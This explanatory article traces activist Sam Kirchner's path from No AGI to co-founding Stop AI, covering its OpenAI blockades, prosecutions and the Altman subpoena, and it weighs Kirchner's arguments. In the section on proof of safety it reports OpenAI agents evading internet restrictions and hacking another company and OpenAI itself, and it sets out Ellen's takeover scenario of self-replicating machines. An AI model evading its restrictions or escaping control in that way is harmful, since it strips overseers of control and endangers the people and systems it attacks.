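# Sam Kirchner: the path to AI-risk activism and the co-founding of Stop AI

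## Who is Sam Kirchner, and how did Kirchner come to protest against AI?

Sam Kirchner is an American activist who campaigned against the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), first under the name No AGI and then as co-founder, with Guido Reichstadter, of Stop AI. That group, from the San Francisco Bay Area, blocked the doors of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and demanded a permanent ban on AI smarter than humans. Kirchner became more widely known in November 2025, after leaving Stop AI and disappearing. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices that month over an alleged threat, as WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* first reported. The public broadcaster KQED later wrote that authorities believed the threats had come from Kirchner; Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat. Kirchner was still missing three months later, when *Inside the AI resistance*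 (Morgan, 2026) described the movement.

The reporting on Kirchner's first protests comes from February 2024, when Kirchner was little known. The short biographies date from after the disappearance, and some of their writers were already arguing about what had gone wrong.

### What the campaign was against

AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual or economically valuable work at least as well as people can. Definitions vary, which affects what a protester is asking a company to stop. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". PauseAI (2024) misquoted this on the event page for a rally that Kirchner helped to organise, replacing "most" with "all", which makes the definition much harder to meet. KQED quotes a looser OpenAI wording, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". The proposal in which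 Stop AI set out its demands equates AGI with "smarter-than-human AI". That definition would exclude a system that only equalled a competent office worker at most tasks, even though such a system would count as AGI in the usual sense.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Stop AI's members fear that AGI could lead to it, according to KALW's *Finding faith in the fight against artificial super intelligence* (2026), a radio report on the group. The group's original website named recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, in which an AI system designs a better AI system, which designs a better one again, according to Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, an opinion piece by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt. In May 2025, Kirchner told Campbell (2025), in *SF protesters warn of 'human extinction'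 with AI's increasing intelligence*, that the group wanted to ban both AGI and superintelligence permanently.

Many people outside the protest groups also want to prohibit superintelligence. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) covers a statement that Steve Bannon signed too. Stop AI wants a permanent ban, whereas the statement's signatories would end theirs once scientists broadly agreed that the technology was safe and controllable.

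Extinction risk is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. The usual argument is that if a system far more capable than people pursues an aim that differs from what people want, it may remove whatever obstructs that aim, including people, and by then nobody may be able to stop it. Morgan gives the standard illustration, philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which a powerful AI instructed to make as many paperclips as possible eliminates humanity in the process. Other people worry more about humans who use AI to wage war or spread disease. Kirchner told Campbell, "If we lose control of it, it will very likely cause human extinction."

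Experts disagree about how likely AI is to wipe out humans. Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'* (2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's report that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, puts the chance at 10% to 20%. His estimate is an expert's judgement, with no past cases to check it against. Morgan recounts that in May 2023, before Kirchner's first reported rally, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publicly ranked the danger with pandemics and nuclear war.

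PauseAI is the larger protest movement from which Stop AI's founders came. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded it in 2023, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, and it is a network of local organisations that want a temporary pause in training the most powerful general AI systems. Holly Elmore, a former animal welfare activist, leads the separately run American organisation, PauseAI US. Its protests stay strictly within the law. In a statement after the lockdown, PauseAI US said that its volunteers sign an agreement to remain nonviolent and law-abiding, that organisers turn away placards with images such as blood, and that one volunteer is assigned to keep the pavement clear. Kirchner met Reichstadter through PauseAI, Morgan reports, and the two later moved away from the group because they wanted to break the law openly and PauseAI would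 not allow it.

### Work and education

Reporters have written little about what Kirchner did before the protests, and their accounts do not fully match. In December 2025, KQED described Kirchner as "a former electrical engineering tech and neuroscience student" who had moved from Seattle to found Stop AI. Techdirt reported that Kirchner had driven for DoorDash and, before that, worked as an electrical technician, with a background in mechanical and electrical engineering.

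KQED and Techdirt agree on the technician's job and on Seattle. Techdirt adds delivery work, which doesn't contradict KQED. They differ on Kirchner's education, with one reporting neuroscience studies and the other an engineering background. Both could be true, since "background" might mean a degree, some courses or years on the job. But neither outlet names a university, a qualification, an employer or a date, so a reader cannot tell whether both descriptions are accurate.

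KQED's version probably deserves more weight. Its reporter, Brian Krans, photographed Kirchner at a protest in February 2025, and KQED quotes an interview Kirchner gave there, so the half-sentence may come from direct contact, though Krans does not give its source. In the Techdirt article, Weiss-Blatt credits The Register and the Bay Area Current for the facts about Reichstadter's career but gives no source for Kirchner's. City Journal also calls Kirchner a former DoorDash driver and electrical technician, but the two accounts may well share an origin, since the Techdirt article quotes City Journal elsewhere. The Techdirt and City Journal articles are both opinion pieces that present Kirchner as an example of radicalisation.

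The electrical technician's job is therefore the firmest item. Neither KQED nor Techdirt mentions any work in AI.

The date of the move is also unclear. KQED ties it to the founding of Stop AI in 2024, but Kirchner was already protesting in San Francisco that February, before Stop AI existed. Neither account dates the move precisely enough to establish whether Kirchner lived in the area by then or had travelled down for the day.

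### No AGI

Before Stop AI, Kirchner ran social media accounts and organised protests under the name No AGI, according to PauseAI US. It is unclear how much of an organisation No AGI was. The technology news site VentureBeat, which met Kirchner in February 2024, called it a "political group" and Kirchner its founder and head. In November 2025, Transformer called it an informal hashtag out of which Stop AI grew. PauseAI's event page lists Kirchner as the only contact for No AGI. None of these sources gives a number of members or names a second organiser. No AGI therefore seems more like a small campaign built around one person than a group in the usual sense, although Kirchner may not have worked alone.

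When Kirchner announced the break with Stop AI in November 2025, the post that KQED linked to came from an account that still carried the No AGI name, though that campaign had ended.

PauseAI US wrote of "protests" in the plural, but the only one from this period with a detailed account is the rally outside OpenAI's San Francisco office on Monday 12 February 2024. That account, in VentureBeat, spells Kirchner's name "Kirchener" throughout. PauseAI's page for the rally lists "Sam Kirchner of No AGI" as co-organiser with Elmore, whom VentureBeat also interviewed and photographed at Kirchner's side.

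### The rally of 12 February 2024

The protest was a response to a change in OpenAI's usage policy, which sets the terms on which customers may use its models. On 10 January 2024 the company removed a passage that had ruled out "military and warfare" uses. According to PauseAI's page, OpenAI did not announce the change. A week later TIME reported that OpenAI would take the Pentagon as a client. The organisers called on OpenAI to end that relationship and accept no military clients. They argued more broadly that if a company rewrites its ethical limits when they become inconvenient, nobody can rely on those limits.

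This grievance was narrower than the event page's slogan, "Stop working with the Pentagon!", suggested. The Pentagon work mentioned in The Decoder's *Pause AI and No AGI activists protest against AGI outside OpenAI office* was on cybersecurity, and OpenAI's revised policy still barred customers from using its services to develop weapons or injure people. The organisers' page included neither fact, so a passer-by could easily have concluded that OpenAI had begun to build weapons. The argument about trust still holds, because it depends on how readily the company changed a published rule, not on what the Pentagon wanted.

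The organisers scheduled the protest for 4.30 to 6 p.m. VentureBeat reported that dozens of people came as OpenAI's employees were leaving for the day. The protesters pleaded with the company's engineers to quit their work on advanced AI systems. VentureBeat does not report how many people came because of No AGI and how many because of PauseAI.

VentureBeat credited both groups, but they did not share the work equally. In November 2025, PauseAI US said that it had been the main organiser and that the rally had followed the group's rules on lawfulness and nonviolence. By then it had strong reason to distance itself from Kirchner. The claim is still believable, because PauseAI US did not deny the collaboration, and the 2024 page on PauseAI's website, written without that motive, listed Elmore first among the contacts.

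The groups made a joint demand about the Pentagon but wanted different things on AGI. VentureBeat asked each organiser what success would look like. Elmore, of PauseAI, wanted "a global, indefinite pause on frontier development of AGI until it's safe", which would allow AGI one day if somebody could show that it was safe. Kirchner, of No AGI, wanted people to understand that "we really shouldn't be building AGI in the first place", and proposed research on whole brain emulation, the reproduction of a human brain's workings in a computer, as the alternative. Evidence of safety would not have satisfied No AGI, because Kirchner also objected to AGI that worked as intended. Kirchner spoke of a "psychological threat", the loss of meaning in people's lives once machines did everything for them.

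Elmore also called for outside regulation, arguing that AI companies could not govern themselves. As an example, Elmore cited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had boasted in June 2023 that the board could fire him. That November, Elmore said, it turned out that the board could not. The Decoder attributes the call for regulation to both groups, but its article relies heavily on VentureBeat's reporting, in which only Elmore makes that call. Kirchner's published remarks to VentureBeat are all about AGI and what it would do to people, and they don't mention regulation or the Pentagon.

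Both groups told VentureBeat that this would probably not be their last protest, but they did not work together for long. City Journal reports that Stop AI began regular protests in April 2024, two months after the rally, and PauseAI US says that it has never worked with Stop AI.

### When and why Kirchner became convinced

The February rally is the first firmly dated event in Kirchner's activism. The No AGI accounts may be older, but neither PauseAI US nor Transformer gives a starting date for them. By that evening Kirchner was convinced enough to lead a campaign and reject AGI outright, so any single change of mind came earlier.

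It is less clear that extinction was Kirchner's main worry at that point. PauseAI's page warned that AI might end humanity, but it introduced Kirchner's own contribution, the psychological threat, as a problem that would remain "even if AGI doesn't kill us". The remarks VentureBeat printed are about work and meaning and do not mention human deaths. But eight months later, on the *For Humanity* podcast of 14 October 2024, which Techdirt quotes, Kirchner said a criminal record did not matter because "we're going to be dead here pretty soon". In another interview, which Techdirt does not date, Kirchner called extinction "our primary concern". The published remarks do not show whether Kirchner became more frightened during 2024 or held both views all along and left extinction to PauseAI in February.

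In interviews, Kirchner gave reasons for thinking AGI dangerous, but the published extracts mention no book, event or conversation that first persuaded Kirchner of it. The neuroscience studies that KQED mentions may be connected to Kirchner's interest in whole brain emulation, though neither KQED nor Kirchner, in VentureBeat's interview, links the two. Other members of Stop AI have described how they came to the cause. Reichstadter told Morgan that the idea of dangerous AI first came up in college and became concrete when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired computer science teacher and one of Kirchner's co-defendants, told KQED about learning at presentations that human lives were at stake.

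## How was Stop AI founded, and what did Kirchner do in its protests?

### The split from PauseAI

Kirchner and Reichstadter met on PauseAI's server on the chat platform Discord, according to The Atlantic. In the published accounts, the two broke with PauseAI over civil disobedience, the open and nonviolent breaking of a law for a political cause, with acceptance of arrest. The accounts differ in how they describe the split.

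According to PauseAI, as quoted in Transformer, Stop AI was formed because PauseAI's leadership "did not allow" the two "to do illegal direct actions". Elmore, the director of PauseAI US, told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, "I kicked them out." The Atlantic's account is closer to the founders' own view that lawful protest was too weak for the danger they saw.

All three accounts could be true. Kirchner and Reichstadter may have proposed blockades, been refused, and kept asking until Elmore expelled them. But only Elmore describes an expulsion, and she did so in April 2026, days after an attempted firebombing of Altman's home had drawn reporters to both groups. PauseAI US then had good reason to show that it had been strict. It is also unclear what Elmore expelled Kirchner from, since he had come to the joint rally of February 2024 as the head of No AGI. None of the accounts dates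 the break, but if City Journal is right that Stop AI's regular protests began in April 2024, it probably came within weeks of that rally.

### Reichstadter, and a third co-founder

Reichstadter, a jeweller with a degree in physics and mathematics according to Techdirt, brought the experience of civil disobedience. Reichstadter had gone on hunger strike over climate change in Miami in April 2022. Two months later, Reichstadter spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling, Morgan reports.

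Most press reports name two founders, but a July 2025 press release from Stop AI (2025) lists Derek Allen as a "co-founder" beside Kirchner and Reichstadter. Techdirt counts only Kirchner and Reichstadter as central organisers from the start, and no published source explains what Allen did in 2024. The group may have given Allen the title later, for work done since.

Reichstadter's exit is also disputed. Morgan writes that Reichstadter left in August 2025 "amid internal disputes". Goldman reports an April 2026 post in which Stop AI said it had removed both Reichstadter and Kirchner during 2025. Reporters continued to treat Reichstadter as a member for months, probably because Reichstadter still shared a court case and press conferences with the group. For example, *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (Levy, 2025) lists a 30-day hunger strike among Stop AI's actions. Reichstadter began that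 strike outside the offices of the AI developer Anthropic on 1 September 2025, after leaving the group if Morgan's date is right.

### The plan

Before the blockade of October 2024, Stop AI's organisers announced that they would sit in front of OpenAI's gate until the police arrested them. They would return each time they were released, until a judge kept them in jail to await trial. Techdirt quotes Remmelt Ellen, one of the organisers, as writing that Kirchner and Reichstadter were "willing to put their body on the line by getting arrested repeatedly".

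They would plead necessity at trial, arguing that a minor crime was justified because it was meant to prevent a greater, imminent harm. Climate activists had tried the same defence with mixed results. The organisers hoped that winning might let them block AI companies' doors as often as they liked. That was optimistic, because a jury's acquittal does not bind other courts.

The word "imminent" was also a difficulty, because nobody had yet built the system that Stop AI feared. That made it hard to argue that sitting in a doorway on a particular Monday would prevent extinction. The organisers seem to have recognised this, since they planned for Kirchner and others to testify about both extinction and the harms they said OpenAI was already causing.

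The defendants also wanted publicity, whatever the verdict. KQED reported that they readily admitted obstructing OpenAI's business and said they were going to court to raise awareness. Kirchner had spoken openly about seeking publicity on the *For Humanity* podcast, in an episode titled "Go to Jail to Stop AI". Techdirt quotes Kirchner as saying, "What I want to do is get on the news."

The group took its tactics from older movements. The Atlantic reports that the founders consulted Gene Sharp's *The Methods of Nonviolent Action* (1973), a catalogue of protest techniques that includes sit-ins, "nonviolent obstruction" and "seeking imprisonment". Morgan and Techdirt name the British climate groups Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil as models. In its proposal, Stop AI relied on the example of Just Stop Oil, crediting its roadblocks and barricades with pushing the British parliament to end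 new oil and gas licences with the support of far less than 1% of the population. Stop AI offered no evidence that the barricades had caused the decision.

Stop AI's stated target was larger. The proposal cited research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, according to which peaceful movements that actively involve 3.5% of a country's people very often overthrow tyrannical governments. It also cited Chenoweth's finding that nonviolent campaigns work about twice as often as violent ones. The proposal said the group would "never turn violent" and would condemn anyone who did.

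Chenoweth's 3.5% figure is about bringing down governments, which is a different kind of demand from banning a technology. The proposal partly acknowledged this by describing the figure as only an illustration of the power of peaceful protest, but it then adopted the figure as its goal. In the United States, 3.5% is roughly 12 million people. Stop AI had four full-time members and about 15 part-time volunteers in early 2025, according to a report in The Register quoted by Techdirt.

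The proposal contained a second theory of success, that a small group could "very easily" stop AGI by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres. Twenty people could not have kept several companies shut for long, especially if most of them were in jail. The blockades make more sense as a way to win attention and recruits, and they were more successful at that. Reichstadter told KQED that they had "gotten attention around the world".

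### The blockades of autumn 2024

According to Techdirt, Stop AI blocked the road in front of OpenAI's office on 12 September 2024. It blocked the entrance on 24 September and again on 21 October, when it had announced a sit-in for noon. The slogan for the 24 September action made the same point about criminal records that Kirchner made on the podcast three weeks later.

According to Techdirt, prosecutors charged Kirchner and Reichstadter over all three protests. The charges are the best evidence of Kirchner's role, but they are weak evidence because Techdirt does not describe what Kirchner did on any of the three days.

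Levy writes that three members chained themselves to OpenAI's doors in 2024 to keep employees from getting to work. KQED and the prosecutors instead describe a chain through the door handles, not around anyone's body, and date it to February 2025. Levy may have conflated the two sets of protests.

### 22 February 2025

The best-documented action took place on a Saturday, when OpenAI's offices were closed. Kirchner, already facing charges from 2024, spoke to the crowd through a bullhorn. According to KQED, he said, "We're gonna lock the doors now to this company," and invited anyone who objected to OpenAI's work to join "this act of civil disobedience". Reichstadter then locked a steel chain through the handles of the front door, and several protesters sat down in front.

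*Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, a press release from the SF District Attorney, gives the prosecution's version, based on evidence from a later trial. OpenAI called 911 and asked the police to remove the protesters. Officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, but they refused. According to the press release, police "cited" them, which usually means giving someone a written order to appear in court, and the chains were then cut off the door.

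The Atlantic reports that the police arrested Kirchner that day, describing the hearing he missed in November 2025 as relating to a February arrest for blocking OpenAI's doors, but the accounts of the protest itself name other people. FOX 11's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* reported three arrests for trespassing, although the group had said beforehand that at least six people would risk arrest. Techdirt, relying on the student newspaper Golden Gate Xpress, names Jacob Freeman, Derek Allen and Reichstadter as the three people in the police van. Transformer also counts three arrests and names Reichstadter. KQED, whose reporter was there, says the police detained several people, including Reichstadter and Kirchner's other co-defendant, Kaufmyn.

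That makes four names for three arrests, so the police may have taken some protesters away and cited others on the spot, possibly including Kirchner. Or The Atlantic may have attached the February protest to a case that also covered the 2024 blockades. Whether Kirchner was arrested is unresolved, but the evidence leans against it, because none of the reports that name the people detained includes Kirchner, who was the most conspicuous speaker and easy to identify. KQED's photograph of Kirchner with the bullhorn confirms that Kirchner was there and spoke.

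Stop AI continued to hold ordinary demonstrations for the rest of the year. Techdirt went through the group's public event listings and found a protest in March 2025 against Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, and protests at OpenAI in April, May, July and October. Some protesters also interrupted events held by people who share their worry about AI. Transformer reports that in February 2025 a protester, whom it does not name, jumped on stage at a conference of the effective altruism movement, which funds much AI safety work, and swore at the speaker and the audience.

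### The prosecution

The defendants faced misdemeanour charges. KQED reports that Kirchner, Reichstadter and Kaufmyn were accused of trespassing "and other charges" over repeated protests outside OpenAI from 2024 onwards. In a statement quoted in The Daily Beast's *Billionaire AI Overlord Ambushed Onstage*, Stop AI said its members would stand trial for blocking OpenAI's front door several times and the road once.

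Techdirt lists Allen as a fourth defendant in October 2025. A Stop AI press release from November 2025, which Techdirt also reproduces, lists only the three defendants KQED names. Either prosecutors had dropped or separated Allen's case by then, or Techdirt's list is wrong.

Techdirt's trial dates are doubtful too. It says that Kirchner and Reichstadter "went on trial" on 6 January 2025, and that a jury trial of all four opened on 20 October. But KQED reported in December 2025 that the three defendants were still awaiting trial, and in 2026 Gazetteer SF, a local news site, called Kaufmyn the first member of Stop AI to stand trial in San Francisco. Techdirt's dates were most likely court dates on which the trial did not go ahead. So Kirchner was charged but never tried, at least up to that point.

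### The Altman subpoena

On 3 November 2025 an investigator from the San Francisco Public Defender's Office, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, climbed on stage at a San Francisco theatre and served Altman with a subpoena, a legal order to give evidence. Altman was appearing there with the basketball coach Steve Kerr. Stop AI claimed credit, and much of the coverage treated the episode as a stunt. According to Quartz's *Sam Altman got served with a subpoena onstage at a live event*, the office said that Altman was "a potential witness in a pending criminal case" and that its staff had already tried to serve him at OpenAI's headquarters and through its online portal.

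Kirchner gave interviews about it as a defendant, and told The Daily Beast that Altman was racing to "build this new most intelligent species on the planet". Stop AI wanted Altman to answer questions about extinction in front of a jury. If OpenAI's chief executive had admitted the danger, it would have supported the necessity defence by helping to show that the defendants' fear was reasonable.

Altman never testified, and members of Stop AI blamed Kirchner. They told SFGATE's *Bay Area tech activist's dramatic disappearance leads to grueling search* that the subpoena "got voided" because Kirchner missed a 21 November hearing where the court was to discuss it. KQED's report of that hearing does not support their account. Altman's lawyers had asked the court to throw out the subpoena, and Judge Maria E. Evangelista left the decision to whichever judge presided over the trial. Evangelista also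 issued a bench warrant for Kirchner, but KQED does not connect the warrant with the subpoena.

A court quashed the subpoena in December, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*, which gives no reason. Kirchner's absence may have contributed, for example by delaying the trial at which Altman was to appear. But only members of the group have said that it did, while they were upset about his disappearance, and the ruling of 21 November left the subpoena standing.

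### What became of the case

Levy reported that the hearing on 21 November ended with a new trial date of 5 December. The day before the trial was due to start, police arrested Reichstadter outside OpenAI for allegedly breaking a judge's order to stay away from the premises, and the court moved the trial to 29 January 2026. In late February, Morgan found Reichstadter still waiting for trial.

Kaufmyn went to trial alone later in the first half of 2026, and only over the protest of 22 February 2025. Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity, and Kaufmyn hoped to subpoena Altman again. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and one of the best-known AI researchers, testified as an expert witness about the dangers of AI. The jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. Neither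 the SF District Attorney nor Gazetteer SF says whether the judge let the jurors consider necessity.

The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said the verdict rejected "the notion that protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end". According to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, Mishaan said the judge, Michael Begert, dismissed the business interference count over free speech concerns. Begert sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, starting on 14 August, and Mishaan expected Kaufmyn to serve seven. Kaufmyn also had to pay fines and fees, or work them off with 128 hours of community service, and stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Kaufmyn had faced up to a year in jail and had guessed the sentence would be 30 days.

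Gazetteer SF's report of the sentence is the latest published report on the case. It does not mention the charges against Kirchner or Reichstadter, and no outcome for either has been reported. Meanwhile, Stop AI had begun to move its demonstrations from OpenAI's doors to City Hall because, Kaufmyn said, the legislators there are "the ones that need to stop those companies".

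## What did Kirchner argue in public, and do the arguments hold?

Kirchner argued that AGI should never be built because nobody could guarantee that it would stay safe, and because even a safe AGI would take away much of what gives people's lives meaning.

### No proof of safety

At the February 2025 protest, Kirchner told KQED that there was "no way to prove that something smarter than us will stay safe forever". Kirchner said such a system might eventually want something that led to human extinction, just as humans have wiped out many less intelligent species. OpenAI had no proof that this wouldn't happen, so in Kirchner's view it was "literally building Skynet", the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

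Stop AI made the same argument in its proposal. It added that the hope of curing cancer or fixing the climate does not justify building AGI without proof that it will be permanently safe.

The premise is true, because tests show how a system behaves during the tests and can't prove how it will behave forever after. But no technology can be proven safe forever. Regulators approve new vaccines without proof that they will never harm anyone, partly because they can withdraw one that turns out to be dangerous. Kirchner's best answer would be that nobody can withdraw AGI after it has killed everyone. That is a good reason to demand far stronger evidence of safety for AGI than for a vaccine, but even very strong evidence is not proof. Somebody who would accept a one-in-a-million risk of extinction could agree with Kirchner about proof and still want to build AGI one day.

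The comparison with other species shows that a more intelligent species can destroy a less intelligent one, but not how likely AI is to destroy humans. Developers have some influence over what an AI system pursues, which the animals that humans wiped out never had over humans. The disagreement is about whether that influence is enough to prevent this outcome.

Events in 2026 gave Kirchner's side better evidence on that point. In *Pause AI Development NOW*, US senator Bernie Sanders (2026) describes how more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got around restrictions meant to keep them off the internet, then hacked another company and OpenAI itself. OpenAI acknowledged that highly capable agents could "take dangerous actions that no human directed". The incident shows a leading developer losing control of its systems, which is more informative than the lack of a proof, though it doesn't show that extinction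 is likely.

### From no proof to 99%

In the October 2024 press release announcing its blockade of OpenAI, Stop AI said the probability of AGI causing human extinction was "greater than 99%". Its reason was that nobody could prove by experiment or mathematics that AGI would never want something fatal to humans.

The number does not follow from the reason given for it. A doctor who cannot prove that a patient will never have a stroke has not shown that the patient will almost certainly have one. Remmelt Ellen, the organiser who posted the release on two online forums, admitted that this was "a reasoning leap" and said that a colleague, whom Ellen did not name, had lacked the space to explain it.

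Ellen then argued that nobody can test AGI for safety in advance, because it does not exist yet, or model everything that a self-modifying system would do to the world around it. Ellen added that engineers know complex systems fail in unexpected ways, and that no control mechanism can catch every failure. AGI would also run on hardware, and making and maintaining it requires extreme temperatures and chemicals that would kill people. As machines copied and redesigned themselves, the versions best at surviving and multiplying would become more common, whatever goals their designers had given them. Ellen concluded that, over a long enough time, the machines would reshape the planet to suit themselves and humans would die out.

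This is a real argument that doesn't depend on AGI "wanting" anyone dead. But it assumes that machines will maintain and reproduce themselves, that people won't be able to intervene, and that no future method of control will be good enough. Ellen pointed to other researchers' work for the limits of control, so the 99% figure is only as reliable as that work. The argument also has no timetable. Ellen wrote of the "long-term risk" and thought predictions of AGI within a year made no sense.

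Readers on both forums objected, mostly to the presentation. One warned that people would notice only the 99% claim in bold and red, look up what experts thought, find that only a fringe agreed, and dismiss the group as cranks. Another doubted that the public checks such claims, because some climate activists had built successful movements while warning of extinction without much scientific support. A third complained that the post spent too long on the 99% and left readers to work out why blocking doors would help. Ellen broadly accepted the criticism of the press release and said there was no time to write a fuller case for the blockades.

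### How soon?

The chance that AGI causes extinction depends heavily on the length of time considered. In a hypothetical case where AGI exists and has a 1% chance of causing extinction in every year that humanity survives, the chance of extinction within *n* years is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is about 3% over three years and passes 99% only after about 459 years. To reach 99% in three years, the yearly risk would have to be about 78%.

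The risk might also fall, for example because people got better at controlling the system. If it started at 1% a year and halved every year, the total would never exceed about 2%, so "forever" does not guarantee disaster. Ellen's conclusion requires the yearly risk to stay high enough for long enough, which is why the claim that control is impossible matters so much.

Members of Stop AI also believed the danger was close. Kaufmyn told KQED that there was "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years" and that the co-defendants, who included Kirchner, believed this too. This is a weaker claim than predicting extinction, but it still needs evidence about the near future, and neither Kirchner's argument nor Ellen's provides any.

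Stop AI's proposal cited forecasts from people in the industry. Elon Musk had said in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human the following year, and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind had given a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. Stop AI admitted that such forecasts could be wrong, but argued that if five years passed without AGI, "that is fine", whereas if AGI arrived in a year or two and nobody had acted, it would be too late. This is a fair reason to prepare early, but it leaves out the harm of acting on a false alarm, even though Stop AI was willing in the same proposal to accept the collapse of infrastructure.

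The proposal placed the point of no return at the moment when AI could invent new AI better than the best human researcher could. The group's worry about this looks stronger than it did in 2024. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI for what tomorrow’s AI* (2026) cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. The estimate supports the claim that AI could advance very quickly, but it doesn't show what AI that capable would do to people.

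### The expert surveys

The October 2024 press release said that AI experts had put the chance of extinction from AGI at 14% to 30%. That range is far below 99%. Ellen explained that the 14% came from a survey by AI Impacts, a project that polls AI researchers, and the 30% was the median answer in a smaller survey. Ellen thought the two did not belong in one range, apparently because the 14% was a mean rather than a median, and warned that people who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer the smaller survey.

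The colleague thought researchers understated the danger because they did not want to believe their profession would end the world. Ellen answered that they might equally overstate it, because they had believed for decades that powerful AI was imminent.

On a later event page, Stop AI gave different numbers. It said that 2,700 AI researchers had put the chance of extinction at 19% in a poll. That figure must be some kind of average, but the wording makes it sound as if the researchers agreed on it. Stop AI also gave Geoffrey Hinton's estimate as 50%, although KQED reported that members often cited him for 20%. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, at 99.99%, was the only expert on the page whose figure matched the group's own.

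The page also overstated a remark by Altman, claiming that he had predicted AGI for 2025. In the proposal's fuller quotation, he was asked what excited him for that year and replied, "AGI, I'm excited for that". He may have meant it as a forecast, but he did not clearly make one.

Stop AI's argument did not depend on the 99% figure, because many people would think a 14% chance of extinction, or even a much lower one, was reason enough to stop.

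### Work, discovery and meaning

Kirchner's second argument, the "psychological threat" raised at the February 2024 rally, applies even if AGI is safe. He told VentureBeat that "in our current society, people derive a lot of meaning from their work". WIRED later quoted a 2024 Stop AI press release in which an organiser said he would find "life not worth living" if AI replaced humans in scientific discovery and took over their jobs. WIRED did not name the organiser, but the other details it gave match Kirchner.

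Many people would feel this loss. It is less clear that it justifies a ban, because Kirchner was describing life "in our current society", and another society might arrange things differently. People already find meaning in raising children, in friendship and in games that computers play better than they do. Discovery may be harder to replace, since part of its value to a scientist is being the first to know. Even so, the argument best supports limits on where people use AI, such as the proposal's provision that members of a profession could vote to keep an AI tool out of their work. A permanent ban on building AGI would also take the choice away from people who would gladly give up their jobs.

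Kirchner's early alternative was whole brain emulation, in which researchers would scan a person's brain in enough detail to record its nerve cells and their connections, then build a computer model in which each simulated cell responds as the real one would. If the copy were accurate enough, it should think and remember as that person does. Nobody had come close to doing this for a human brain, which has tens of billions of nerve cells. Emulation appealed to Kirchner because it "keeps human thought at the forefront of intelligence". Stop AI's proposal kept almost the same phrase but did not mention emulation.

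Emulation fails both of Kirchner's tests. An emulated person could run faster than a living one, copy itself and perhaps improve itself, and nobody could prove that it would stay safe forever. It could also take people's jobs. It would start with human values, which is an advantage over an AI system built from scratch, but humans have often harmed one another despite having those values.

### The 2024 interview

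On the *For Humanity* podcast in October 2024, Kirchner explained what he thought these beliefs justified. The host, John Sherman, withdrew the episode after Kirchner disappeared, so the available quotations come from other people, mostly Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the group who kept a copy of the video and quoted it in Techdirt.

Kirchner said in the interview that criminal records also did not matter if people handed control to AI and so made later extinction certain. The deadline Kirchner feared was therefore partly for losing control, and the deaths would come later. Techdirt attributes to Kirchner the line "Getting arrested is nothing if we're all gonna die".

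The words "I'm willing to DIE for this" come from a since-deleted tweet promoting the episode. Without the surrounding conversation, it is hard to tell what Kirchner meant. The group used similar language in its proposal when it discussed helping people in China and Russia resist their governments, writing that members "should be prepared to die in that peaceful resistance". If Kirchner meant it the same way, the remark is about accepting danger, not harming anyone.

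None of Techdirt's quotes from the interview are about nonviolence. The closest evidence is the group's written pledge never to turn violent and Kirchner's call for civil disobedience outside OpenAI four months later.

Kirchner also wanted a prosecutor to charge OpenAI's executives with "attempted murder of eight billion people". In a press release for the November 2025 court hearing, Kirchner again likened allowing OpenAI to build superintelligence to allowing murder. Attempted murder requires an intent to kill. Executives who knowingly risked everyone's lives might be reckless, which is itself a serious charge, but Kirchner treated a disputed risk as a deliberate crime. People also disagree about whether such language makes violence more likely.

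### Where the demand for a ban stands

Stop AI demanded far more than a ban on AI smarter than humans. It asked governments to destroy every general-purpose model at least as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and to outlaw all AI-generated text, images, audio and video. It also wanted them to eventually limit the training of any neural network, the type of program behind most modern AI, to 10¹² calculations. The group compared this limit to the power of the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, confusing the total number of calculations with the number per second. An ordinary laptop can do 10¹² calculations in seconds, so the limit would rule out nearly every neural network in use. Kirchner's argument about systems smarter than people does not justify going that far.

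Stop AI claimed public support, citing a 2023 AI Policy Institute poll in which 63% of Americans said regulators should actively prevent superintelligence. But Ellen expected that most Americans did not yet feel strongly about the issue, because answering a poll takes little effort.

The idea of a ban has since moved into mainstream politics. The Future of Life Institute issued the superintelligence statement of October 2025, as Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) reported, and hundreds of public figures signed it. The institute's 2023 call for a six-month halt had not persuaded Silicon Valley. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill against superintelligence drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, but the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that bills of this kind very rarely become law.

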